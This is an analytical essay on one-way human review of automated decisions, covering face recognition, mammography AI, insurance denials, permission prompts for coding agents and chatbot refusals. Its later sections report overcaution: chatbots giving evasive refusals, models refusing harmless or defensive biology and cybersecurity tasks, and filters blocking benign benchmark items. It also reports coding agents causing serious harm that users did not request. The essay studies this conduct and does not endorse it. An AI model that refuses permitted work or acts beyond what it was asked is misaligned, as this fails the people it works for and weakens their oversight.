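
### Checking the faces that software has matched

Face recognition software scores how alike two photographs are and counts them as a match if the score passes a threshold. When police use it to search for a suspect, a match is a flag. A false alarm is a match between photographs of two different people, and a miss is a failure to match two photographs of the same person.

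In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) measured how many false matches people catch. They ran four commercial algorithms on passport-style photographs of about 2,000 people and collected pairs of different people whom each algorithm would wrongly match. Some pairs would match only at a loose setting, while others would match even at a strict one. Stricter settings have a lower *false match rate*, the share of comparisons between different people that end in a match.

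The reviewers were 801 volunteers with no training in comparing faces. Each judged 12 pairs from one algorithm, nine of them false matches and three true ones, on a seven-point scale from certainly different people to certainly the same person. Nobody told them what the algorithm had decided. With "not sure" treated as "different", the results for the false matches were:

| Settings between which the false match drops out | Reviewers wrongly accepted | d′ |
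|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 |
| 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | 1.70 |
| 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million | 21% | 1.24 |

Reviewers caught more than 90% of the false matches in the loosest band and about 80% in the strictest. A stricter setting removes pairs that people also find easy to tell apart and leaves the closest look-alikes.

Edakoth and colleagues also report that reviewers became less inclined to answer "different" in the strictest band. But the pairs came in random order with no labels, so reviewers could not apply a separate standard to each band. Because *c* is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, it also changes when false matches look more like true ones, so the reviewers' willingness to answer "different" may not have changed.

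How often reviewers missed errors also depended on the algorithm. In the strictest band, they wrongly accepted about 17% of the false matches from two of the four algorithms and about 29% from the one whose errors they missed most often, although all four were similarly accurate on their own. An agency that compares only the algorithms' accuracy could therefore buy the one whose mistakes its staff are least able to catch.

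Edakoth and colleagues warn that strict settings may increase the risk in police work, because reviewers detect a smaller share of the errors. But strict settings also produce far fewer errors. Suppose police search a database of a million people for someone who isn't in it:

| False match rate | False matches the software declares | False matches left after review |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 89 |
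| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 12 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 3 |

These figures apply the volunteers' error rates to each band and assume that reviewers accept every false match that would pass even the one-in-a-million setting. The share of false matches that gets past reviewers more than triples, but the number of innocent people identified falls from 89 to three. Real reviews may be less accurate, since police photographs are often poor and officers who know that software picked a face may defer to it. Trained examiners would probably do better than the volunteers.

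The volunteers also accepted only 67% of the true matches. If police reviewers did the same, they would discard a third of the correct identifications, while the algorithms missed 1% or less at these settings. This comparison overstates the reviewers' errors, because the experiment used the true matches with the lowest scores, and the large share of false matches may have encouraged people to answer "different". Still, a reviewer who can only reject matches will add some misses and cannot correct the software's.

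Requiring two people to confirm each match, as the AI Act does, removes more false matches but also more true ones. If two such reviewers erred independently, about 4% of the strictest band's false matches would pass review, along with only 45% of its true matches. More of both would pass if the reviewers found the same faces confusing.

How much the software's own misses matter depends on what a match leads to. At an automated passport gate, a match lets the traveler through, so a traveler the software fails to match will notice and can ask for help. In a police search, a person the software fails to match has no reason to complain, and the investigators don't know they have missed anyone.

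### A safety net for radiologists

In PRAIM, a German breast-screening study, an AI checked the radiologists' readings. Two radiologists in the German program read each woman's scans independently. If either sees something suspicious, a conference of at least three radiologists decides whether to recall her for more tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compared 260,739 women whose scans at least one radiologist read using AI software with 201,079 women whose scans both radiologists read without it.

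The software's *safety net* works only after a radiologist has read a scan as normal. If the AI considers that scan highly suspicious, an alert marks the suspicious area, and the radiologist accepts or rejects the suggestion. The alert can lead a radiologist to change a normal reading to a suspicious one, but no similar alert appears when a radiologist has flagged a healthy woman's scan.

The AI found 3,959 scans suspicious enough for an alert, and radiologists saw 2,233 alerts after reading a scan as normal. They accepted 1,077 of these alerts, which led to 541 recalls. Of the women recalled, 204 had cancer and 337 did not, so the alerts caused about 1.7 needless recalls for each cancer found. Most people would accept that ratio, although the second radiologist might have spotted some of the 204 cancers without an alert.

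After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with the AI and 38.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Recalls didn't rise, even though the safety net can only add them. The 541 recalls amount to about two per 1,000 women. Alerts are rare, and the conference rejected about half of the cases in which a radiologist had accepted the AI's suggestion. A step that only adds flags can therefore lead to few extra recalls if a later step clears many of the flagged cases.

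That limits the increase but doesn't explain why the overall rate was no higher. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that a second feature may have offset it. The software tagged about 59% of scans in the AI group as "normal", and radiologists may have been less likely to recall a woman after seeing the tag. The unadjusted counts don't support this. Radiologists recalled 12.3 per 1,000 women with normal-tagged scans in the AI group, compared with 10.8 per 1,000 in the other group, where the AI made the same assessment but nobody saw it. However, different radiologists read different scans, so these counts aren't conclusive.

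Radiologists could have recalled fewer women. In the AI group, they recalled 1,905 women whose scans the AI had tagged as normal, and 20 of them had cancer. That is about 94 needless recalls per cancer, compared with 1.7 for the safety net. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that if nobody had read the normal-tagged scans, recalls would have been 15% lower than without AI, while cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher. An alert prompting radiologists to reconsider such recalls might prevent some of them without leaving 57% of scans unread.

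Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected. Two to three years of follow-up should reveal some of them. The safety net also can't help radiologists find cancers that the AI misses.

The benefit of the extra detections is hard to judge from the totals. Much of the increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. Some of these cases would never have become dangerous, so finding them leads to unnecessary treatment. Detections of invasive cancer rose only from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance.

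PRAIM was also not randomized, because radiologists chose scan by scan whether to use the software. Some used it for scans tagged as normal and switched to their usual program for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues used statistical weighting to correct for this, and several other methods gave similar results. The research team included staff of Vara, the company that makes the software.

### Insurance denials and appeals

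American health insurers often require *prior authorization*: a doctor must get the insurer's approval before giving a treatment. A denial counts as a flag here, so a false alarm is denying treatment the patient needs, and a miss is approving treatment the patient doesn't need.

The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) allows an insurer's ordinary staff to approve a request for care, but only a physician or another qualified health professional may deny or modify one on grounds of medical necessity. An AI "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on those grounds. The sentence reserving any "determination of medical necessity" for clinicians refers back to the rule about denials, so it does not appear to cover approvals.

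A clinician who reviews only proposed denials can correct a wrong denial but will never see a wrong approval. Requiring this review also makes denials more expensive for the insurer. If a review costs $50, an insurer that would save $40 by refusing a test does better to approve it, even if the test is useless. For a $20,000 operation, the cost of review hardly matters, so the requirement protects patients least from the insurer's financial motives when a denial would save the most.

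The value of the review also depends on whether the reviewer actually considers each case. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), by the health policy research organization KFF, describes a case in which the US Department of Labor accused a claims administrator of denying claims in bulk without assessing each patient's need. The administrator settled, and a fund now compensates people for improper denials.

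Patients or their doctors can appeal a denial, which gives the insurer another chance to correct a wrongful one. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers the private plans that many older Americans choose instead of traditional Medicare. In 2024, the insurers denied 7.7% of requests (4.1 million) in whole or in part. Patients or doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly.

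About 380,000 denials ended in a reversal and about 3.6 million went unchallenged. The 80.7% reversal rate can't be applied to the unchallenged denials, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. Some reversals may also have happened only because the doctor sent in a missing document. But if one in ten of the unchallenged denials was wrong, they would include about as many errors as successful appeals corrected.

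Figures from traditional Medicare in 2022 suggest that the success rate of appeals depends on who appeals. Patients or suppliers appealed only 1.5% of denials for certain medical equipment and won 64% of those appeals. For ambulance transport, they appealed nearly 20% of denials and won 26% of those appeals. The two services differ in other ways, but a high success rate when few denials are appealed is weak evidence about the denials that nobody contested.

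The newest figures cover 2025 and three insurance markets. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives these averages for the largest insurers' standard, nonurgent requests:

| Market | Requests denied | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---:|---:|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care (for people with low incomes) | 14% | 47% |
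| Affordable Care Act marketplace | 18% | 43% |

The 67% and 80.7% figures cover different insurers and requests, so they don't show a fall over time. In Medicare Advantage, an independent organization automatically reviews any denial that the insurer upholds on appeal. Federal inspectors have suggested that this may lead insurers to examine the first appeal more carefully, which may partly explain the difference between the markets. Insurers don't have to publish how many appeals they received, so nobody can calculate from these figures what share of all denials they reversed.

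Insurers publish no reversal rate for the tens of millions of requests they approve. They do review some claims later and may find that they paid for unnecessary treatment, but by then the patient has already had it.

### The spread of laws on AI denials

Other states are adopting similar rules. Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists seven. The laws in Washington, Iowa and Alabama are already in force, and those in Colorado, Georgia and Utah take effect in January 2027. Illinois's law, which concerns insurers that pay a claim at a lower rate than the doctor billed, takes effect in 2028.

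Most of these laws concern decisions against the patient. Iowa, for example, lets an AI do the first review of a request but prohibits using it as the sole basis for a denial, delay or downgrade. The laws in Alabama and Georgia refer more broadly to coverage decisions, which might include approvals. The word "sole" also makes the prohibition narrow, since a clinician who spends a few seconds agreeing with an AI's proposed denial has arguably added a second basis for it.

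State rules don't apply to many people's insurance anyway. Federal law exempts employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves from most state insurance rules, and most workers with employer insurance are in such plans, according to KFF's review of the regulations. Separate federal rules require a health professional to review medical-necessity denials in Medicare Advantage. The Trump administration has asked Congress to override many state laws on AI, and it isn't clear whether the insurance rules would remain in force.

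Since January 2026, traditional Medicare patients in six states have needed advance approval for more than a dozen procedures under a pilot called WISeR, in which technology companies use AI to handle the requests. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, reports that a clinician must review every denial but that the companies' pay depends on how much spending their denials prevent. In the pilot's first months, regulators wrote to four of the six companies about problems that included backlogs and questionable patterns of denials. In July, Senate Republicans defeated an attempt to end the pilot (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*).

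A company loses its payment for a denial if the patient wins an appeal. This deterrent is weak if few wrongly denied patients appeal. In traditional Medicare in 2022, only about 2% of prior authorization denials ended in a successful appeal. At that rate, a company would keep its payment for about 98% of denials. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, can also cut payments for inaccurate or late decisions, which may be the stronger safeguard because it doesn't rely on patients to appeal.

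### Permission prompts for AI agents

An AI agent that writes software may need to delete files, install programs or send data to another computer. Many of these agents ask the user before doing so. The user can approve or block the action, but sees only what the agent has proposed.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most proposed commands are presumably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness. To test how well people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command that had no real effect if approved.

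Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. Testers blocked it about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. In August, Anthropic began making this classifier the default reviewer on several of its plans, so users no longer approve each action.

The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the same test, so nobody can calculate its d′.

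If nearly all of the 3% of prompts that ordinary users reject are harmless, their false-alarm rate is about 3%. Combining this with the testers' hit rate of 13.6% gives a rough d′ of 0.8 and a criterion of about 1.5. The figures come from different groups, but they suggest that people have a slight ability to tell dangerous commands from safe ones and demand far too much evidence before blocking. They lean the opposite way from a cautious judge, perhaps because blocking a command immediately delays their own work, while dangerous commands are rare.

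Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions themselves and 2.4% of those that used the classifier. Users chose which mode to work in, so differences between their projects could explain some of this gap.

Neither a person nor a classifier can use a permission prompt to correct an omission. If an agent doesn't try to back up a database before changing it, no prompt about the backup appears. The user finds out only if something goes wrong.

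Users are more likely to notice an omission when the agent presents a whole plan, because they can compare the plan with their own idea of the job and look for missing steps. A single command gives them little to compare. Users reject 39% of plans, though some of those rejections must be about taste or a misunderstood request rather than safety.

### When one-way review makes sense

Reviewing only one kind of output can be the right choice if one error is much worse than the other. Suppose a dangerous command would destroy 100 hours of work, and blocking a harmless one wastes two minutes while the agent asks for permission. Allowing the dangerous command is 3,000 times as bad as blocking the harmless one, so it makes sense to block any command with more than about a one-in-3,000 chance of being dangerous. Anthropic's classifier follows this logic by focusing on actions that are destructive,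 irreversible or directed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

An error that the reviewer can't correct does less harm if it is reversible. A user can usually run a blocked command later, and an agent's omission is often just as easy to repair. But if an agent fails to back up a database before it is deleted, nobody can make the backup afterward.

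An error is reversible in practice only if someone challenges it. Suppose a wrongful denial causes a patient 10 units of harm if it stands and one unit if the insurer reverses it. If every wrongly denied patient appealed and won, the average harm would be one unit. If only one in ten did, the average would be 9.1 units, close to the 10 units with no appeals. When few patients appeal, an insurer can't defend careless denials by pointing to the right to appeal.

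Bail is a poor candidate for one-way review because wrongful detention and wrongful release can both do permanent harm. A court can release someone who should never have been in jail, but it can't give back the weeks they spent there. Correcting only one of these errors is therefore justified only if it does much more harm than the other, and people disagree about how large that difference is.

Even where both errors matter, one-way review can reduce both if the agency adjusts the AI to suit the reviewer. Take the invented AI with 40 misses and 80 false alarms, and a skilled reviewer who can only clear flags. This person clears 80% of the false alarms and mistakenly clears 5% of the hits. The agency could also lower the AI's threshold until it catches 90% of harmful cases, which doubles its false alarms to about 160:

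| | Flags to review | Final misses | Final false alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI alone | none | 40 | 80 |
| Reviewer, original threshold | 240 | 48 | 16 |
| Reviewer, lower threshold | 340 | 29 | 32 |

With the lower threshold, the AI and reviewer together make fewer errors of both kinds than the AI makes alone. The reviewer still can't correct misses, but the AI makes fewer of them. It also raises more false alarms, which the reviewer can correct. A police force could do the same by lowering the match threshold in its face recognition system, provided its examiners were good enough at rejecting the additional false matches.

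The plan depends on the reviewer staying alert with 100 more flags to read. If fatigue cut the share of false alarms cleared from 80% to 30%, 112 false alarms would remain, more than the AI makes without any reviewer. Anthropic's testers had a drop of about that size in their ability to catch dangerous commands over a long session. Radiologists using the German safety net had less to review, since they saw an alert on fewer than one scan in 100. But an AI that sends so few cases to review must leave more of the other errors uncorrected.

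## When corrections become training data

An agency that retrains its AI on past decisions also trains it on the overseer's corrections. If nearly all of those corrections add flags, the next version of the AI will tend to flag more people even before human review. The size of the increase depends on how the overseer chooses whom to flag.

### A threshold that moves once and one that keeps moving

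Suppose an agency retrains the AI from the running example after every 1,000 cases and treats each final decision as the right answer. The overseer ranks people exactly as the AI does but applies a fixed, lower threshold, which wrongly flags 152 of the 800 harmless people. In the first round, the overseer adds about 91 flags. The retrained AI learns the same threshold, so in the second round it flags the people the overseer would have added, and the overseer almost never overrides it. The AI alone now makes about 21 misses and 152 false alarms.

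After retraining, the share of people the AI classifies correctly falls from 88% to 83%. The agency could easily mistake the change for progress, because the AI's recommendations now match nearly all of the final decisions, up from 91%. An agency that fears misses as much as the overseer does may be content with the lower accuracy, though it never had to decide whether to accept it.

A different overseer has no fixed threshold. This person compares the permitted cases with one another and flags the ones that look worst, perhaps because a supervisor expects a certain number of overrides. In every round, the overseer wrongly flags a tenth of the correct permits. Suppose, generously, that they also keep catching half of the remaining misses, and that the AI learns every override:

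| Rounds | Correct permits | False alarms | Misses | False alarms added per miss prevented in that round |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 720 | 80 | 40 | |
| 1 | 648 | 152 | 20 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 583 | 217 | 10 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 525 | 275 | 5 | 12 |
| 4 | 472 | 328 | 2.5 | 21 |
| 5 | 425 | 375 | 1.25 | 38 |

After five rounds, the court jails nearly half of all harmless defendants. No single round looks alarming, because the overseer never reverses more than about an eighth of the AI's decisions to release. But the number of harmless defendants jailed to prevent one dangerous release rises tenfold.

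Real overseers probably fall between these two. People in the search experiments that Kunar describes demanded more evidence as targets became rarer, and an overseer who did the same would slow the process down. The share of permits the overseer overrides helps distinguish the cases, since it drops to almost nothing with a fixed threshold but stays above 10% in the table.

Strict one-way correction also makes the change hard to reverse. Suppose a lenient overseer replaces a strict one. The AI now flags people whom the new overseer would release, but the new overseer can't clear flags, so the disagreement never enters the next batch of training data. Even a brief fright could have a lasting effect. The mid-Atlantic judges who detained more people after a shocking case were back to normal by their fourth shift. If an agency had retrained an AI on their decisions before then, and overseers could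 only add flags, the AI would have continued to flag more people.

### Which overrides an AI can learn

An AI can copy an override only if it can predict the override from the facts it has, so retraining mostly averages out scattered overrides. Suppose the overseer picks the 72 harmless people at random. In any group of similar cases that the AI permitted, about nine in ten will still be labeled "permit", so a model that predicts the more common label will go on permitting them all.

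When overrides follow a pattern, retraining can instead extend them to more defendants. Suppose 100 of the permitted defendants have an out-of-state address and the overseer flags 60 of them. The retrained AI may flag all 100, including the 40 the overseer did not flag. In Angelova and colleagues' study, the less accurate judges held such an address against defendants far more than the better judges did. An AI with access to addresses could learn this habit from their overrides and apply it to every defendant with an out-of-state address.

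Scattered overrides can still move the threshold if the agency tunes the AI to reproduce the total number of flags. The agency would then lower the threshold until the AI flagged 92 more people, selected by the AI's scores rather than the overseer's reasons.

Retraining also tends to lose the most valuable overrides. If an overseer changes a decision because of something the defendant said, and nobody records the statement, the AI can't learn from it. Angelova and colleagues' model of the better judges had this problem, and it lost the judges' advantage over the algorithm. A court that retrains its AI on overrides could therefore teach it the judges' habits without the knowledge that made their decisions better.

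Human feedback can also bias an agent away from caution. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, so an agent trained on their approvals would learn that almost any command is acceptable.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

An agency could avoid copying its overseers' decisions by training on outcomes instead, so that each label records whether a released defendant went on to offend. But it would have outcomes only for the people the court released, which is known as the problem of selective labels. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalizing this problem for machine learning in 2017. Medical researchers had long studied a closely related problem called *verification bias*, which arises when only some patients receive the definitive test for a disease.

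Which errors stay hidden depends on which decision reveals the truth. In breast screening, a flag leads to more tests, so doctors soon learn which flags were false alarms, while a missed cancer may stay hidden for years. Child-welfare hotlines are similar, because investigators visit only the families a worker has screened in. In bail cases, permitting release reveals the truth, so a court that used the invented AI without an overseer would eventually discover many of its 40 misses but none of its 80 false alarms.

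An overseer who adds flags makes this worse. Of the 92 people the overseer detains, 72 would have stayed out of trouble if released, showing that the override was a mistake. Because they are detained, neither the overseer nor the AI ever receives that evidence. The only errors that become visible are misses, so more caution always seems justified.

Training an AI on an overseer's decisions passes on the overseer's caution, but training it on the observed outcomes can make defendants look safer than they are, because a perceptive overseer has already removed the riskiest. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records and 30 of them would cause harm if released. The judge notices something worrying about 40 of them, such as a threat made in the courtroom, and detains those 40, including 22 who would have caused harm. Only eight of the 60 released defendants, or 13%, cause harm. An AI trained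 on those outcomes would put the risk for this kind of record at 13% when it is really 30%. If the AI then decided alone, it would release too many people.

*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring what the judge saw leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), the method gives only a range of possible answers if the judge knows more than the algorithm. A single answer requires assuming that the recorded facts account for who was released and that every kind of defendant had some chance of release.

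The second assumption fails when overseers always block a certain kind of case. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) calls this assumption rarely reasonable, because the cases that people find easiest to block never appear in the labeled data. Bail researchers can fill in missing outcomes by comparing strict judges with lenient ones, but this works only if the lenient judges release some defendants of each kind.

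One proposed remedy is to train the model on outcomes and on the decisions where experts consistently agree. In simulations of a child-welfare hotline, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) found that this combination performed best except in the scenario designed to make it fail. The method is dangerous when correction is one-way, because if every overseer flags the same kind of harmless person, perhaps because they all fear the same bad publicity, it would count their agreement as evidence that they are right.

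### Apple tasting and the need to explore

*Apple tasting* is a mathematical model of one-sided feedback, named by David Helmbold, Nicholas Littlestone and Philip Long. A learner accepts or rejects each item in a sequence and finds out the truth only about the items it accepts, much as a person has to bite into an apple to know whether it is good. Wrong rejections count as mistakes, but the learner never learns of them. In the standard model, as *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025) explains, the learner sees the true label after every prediction.

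In bail decisions, accepting a defendant means releasing them. Suppose there are many kinds of defendant, all harmful except one, and the system isn't told which. With full feedback, the system could detain everyone until feedback revealed the first wrongful detention, and release that kind of defendant from then on, having made one mistake. One-sided feedback never reveals a wrongful detention, so the system could go on detaining the harmless kind forever.

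The only way to find out is to explore by releasing some people whom the system would otherwise detain. If it releases each of them with probability *q*, it makes at most about *q*T wrong releases over T cases. It also detains people of the harmless kind about 1/*q* times, on average, before a test release shows that they are harmless. The total, *q*T + 1/*q*, is smallest when *q* is 1/√T, which gives 2√T mistakes. Over 10,000 cases, the court would release one flagged person in 100 as a test and make up to about 200 mistakes instead of one.

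Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Apple Tasting* that this kind of growth is typical of a class of problems. They considered learners choosing among a set of rules, one of which is always right. Under apple tasting, the expected number of mistakes stays constant or grows in proportion to √T or T, depending on the set of rules. With full feedback, √T growth doesn't occur. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a learner that can also choose which case to take next but still gets no feedback when it rejects a case.

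Real courts have no rule that is always right, and a wrong release may harm someone. Exploration does the least harm where the existing decisions are most often wrong. Two-thirds of the AI's 240 original flags are correct, but only 20 of the overseer's 92 additions are. If the court released ten of those 92 people at random, it would expect to free about eight harmless people and two harmful ones. Their outcomes would give the court its first evidence of how often its overrides were wrong.

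### Raters who could only report harm

Chatbot developers ran into a version of this problem when they trained chatbots on human ratings. Here a refusal is the flag, so a miss is a harmful answer to a dangerous request, and a false alarm is a refusal to answer a harmless one. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the preference model, learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the preference model scores highly.

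*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt at Anthropic to train chatbots using crowdworkers' choices between pairs of answers. Some crowdworkers asked a model for help and chose the more helpful answer. Others tried to provoke it into bad behavior and chose the more harmful one. Many of the resulting chatbots gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

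Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained the models too much on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness. The models could probably score very well on harmlessness with a reply such as "I can't answer that", and learning when to give it is easier than learning to be helpful. Because workers had pointed out only the worse answer, the models learned from the data what to avoid but not how to respond thoughtfully to a harmful request.

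Eight months later, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) more bluntly attributed the evasive answers to crowdworkers rewarding evasiveness in response to harmful inputs. But the task was one-sided, so even raters who cared equally about harmful answers and needless refusals would have produced much the same data. Someone who has to pick the more harmful of two answers can't mark a refusal as needless, just as a social worker in California can't lower an initial risk score. Raters could penalize a refusal only in the separate helpfulness task.

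*Constitutional AI* replaced crowdworkers' harm ratings with a model's. A model first criticized and rewrote its own answers according to a short list of written principles. Then a model used such principles to compare pairs of answers, and its choices supplied the harm ratings. People still rated helpfulness. The new assistant was less harmful than earlier ones at the same level of helpfulness, and it explained its objections instead of dodging the question.

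The crowdworkers who evaluated it were also given a new instruction to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. This narrowed the gap in harmlessness scores between the older models trained only to be helpful and those also trained to be harmless. Raters' apparent preference for refusals therefore depended at least partly on the developer's instructions.

### A reward that penalizes both errors

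For several years, OpenAI trained its models to either answer a request in full or refuse it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how badly this can work, using a technical question about setting off a fireworks material from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model answered one version in detail but flatly refused another that sought the same information in more suspicious words.

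Their alternative, which OpenAI used in GPT-5, scores the answer instead of classifying the request:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A detailed answer that enables serious harm gets 0 for safety, so its reward is 0 however useful it is. A bare refusal of a harmless question might get 1 for safety but only 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. An answer that covers the safe part of a risky question might get 1 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.6. A refusal can still earn a good score if the model gives its reasons and offers a useful alternative.

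The formula penalizes both errors but doesn't settle how much of one to accept to avoid the other. Suppose a full answer to a borderline question would be perfectly helpful. It beats the partial answer's 0.6 if the grader gives it 0.7 for safety, but loses if the grader gives it 0.5. A grader that scores borderline answers harshly can therefore still produce an overcautious model.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise similar models, one with refusals and one with safe completions. Human reviewers compared how the two models answered 2,000 real prompts about illicit behavior. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

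Fewer needless refusals may not account for most of that improvement. In a larger test of about 9,000 prompts, scored by a model, helpfulness rose only a little on benign requests but a lot on malicious ones, where the new model offered warnings and alternatives instead of a flat refusal. The method clearly produced better refusals, but there is weaker evidence that it produced fewer mistaken ones.

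### Measuring needless refusals beside harmful answers

A refusal rate alone can't show whether a model is careful or merely reluctant. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests 19 models on biology research, therefore supplements its 141 main prompts with 15 that a well-aligned model should almost always refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 likewise measures both errors, using prompts in seven languages. It tests each model with no added instructions and again on claude.ai, where a written *system prompt* tells the model how to behave:

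| Model | Harmful answers, no system prompt | Harmful answers, claude.ai | Needless refusals, no system prompt | Needless refusals, claude.ai |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

Harmful answers are measured as a share of harmful requests, and needless refusals as a share of benign ones. By this measure, both errors are rare, and for most of the models needless refusals are rarer than harmful answers. But the test requests are clearly harmful or clearly benign, and Anthropic ran the tests without the additional filters it uses when its models are available to the public.

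Harder tests give very different results. *TenetBench* (2026) contains 279 requests that conflict with professional codes of ethics, each paired with a similar harmless request. Sonnet 5 refused 187 of the conflicting requests (67%) and seven of the harmless ones (2.5%). Among the models tested, those that avoided conflicts more often also tended to refuse slightly more harmless requests.

*BioFirewall* (2026) tested models on screening biological sequences for danger. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 57 of the 100 stand-ins for toxins and 37 of the 100 harmless sequences. Opus 4.8 refused 71 and 18, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 refused none. The d′ of the refusals, a measure of how well they separated toxin stand-ins from harmless sequences, was about 1.5 for Opus 4.8 and only 0.5 for Sonnet 5, so the two models differed in discrimination as well as in any threshold for refusing.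 Even refusing the toxin stand-ins was hardly a success, though, because the task was defensive and required models to examine them.

Those refusals also create selective labels. *BioFirewall* can measure the accuracy of Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 only on the roughly half of the sequences that they screened. They refused toxins more often than harmless sequences, so that half isn't representative of the full set.

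### Raters, training prompts or written rules

Needless refusals could also come from the choice of training prompts. When Anthropic's early chatbots gave exaggerated replies, Bai, Jones and colleagues partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, which didn't require raters to judge answers differently. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes how stronger safety training can make a model reject harmless prompts that resemble toxic ones, such as "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a computer program. If the training data contained many violent requests with the word "kill" and few innocent ones, a model could learn to refuse the innocent ones even if raters judged every answer correctly.

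The evidence for the effect of written rules is more direct. On claude.ai, the system prompt lowers the rate of harmful answers for all four models in the table and raises the rate of needless refusals. Opus 5's d′ hardly changes (4.9 without the prompt and 4.8 with it), but its criterion falls from about 0.67 to 0.21, so the instructions moved its threshold without any new ratings.

Filters outside the model can have a much larger effect. *GlobeBench* (2026) tests how well models can simulate environments in text. Of its 1,632 items, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 each refused about 41%, Opus 5 refused 64% and Fable 5 refused 80%. In 99.4% of these refusals, the stated reason was Anthropic's restriction on harmful cybersecurity content. Most of the items were presumably harmless, since the benchmark measures ability rather than safety. In Anthropic's own tests, which used no filters or system prompt,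 three of these models refused fewer than one in 1,000 benign requests. The requests were different, but if the models had learned from raters to refuse too often, that tendency should have appeared in both sets of tests.

Some of this caution is deliberate. Because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking than its predecessors, Anthropic gave its cybersecurity filters a wider safety margin and accepted that they would block some benign work. Anthropic can also reverse such choices quickly. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms. The current model, Fable 5.2, still passes many biology and cybersecurity questions to less capable models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page.

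In current models, rules and filters explain the largest known groups of needless refusals better than raters do. Raters may also contribute, since Anthropic still uses crowdworkers to choose between answers and evaluate safety. To isolate their effect, a developer would have to train two models with the same prompts and rules, changing only what it asked the raters.

A developer that sets a cautious filter resembles an overseer who fears blame. If someone used the developer's model to build a weapon, it might become news worldwide, but few people notice when a biologist has to rephrase a question. Unlike a bail court, the developer can read a sample of blocked requests and judge which were harmless. It can't know what each user would have done with the answer, but many requests, like the one about the Python process, are harmless no matter who asks.

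## Measuring and repairing one-way correction

An agency that reports only how often its staff override the AI can miss one-way correction completely. In the running example, the overseer who only adds flags makes 92 overrides in 1,000 cases, a rate of 9.2%. Of these, 20 are right, so their *precision*, the share of overrides that prove correct, is 22%. Compare this person with a two-way overseer who makes just as many overrides but splits them evenly between adding flags and clearing them:

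| | One-way overseer | Two-way overseer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Permits changed to flags | 92 (20 right) | 46 (10 right) |
| Flags changed to permits | 0 | 46 (10 right) |
| Override rate | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| Precision | 22% | 22% |
| Final misses | 20 | 66 |
| Final false alarms | 152 | 106 |

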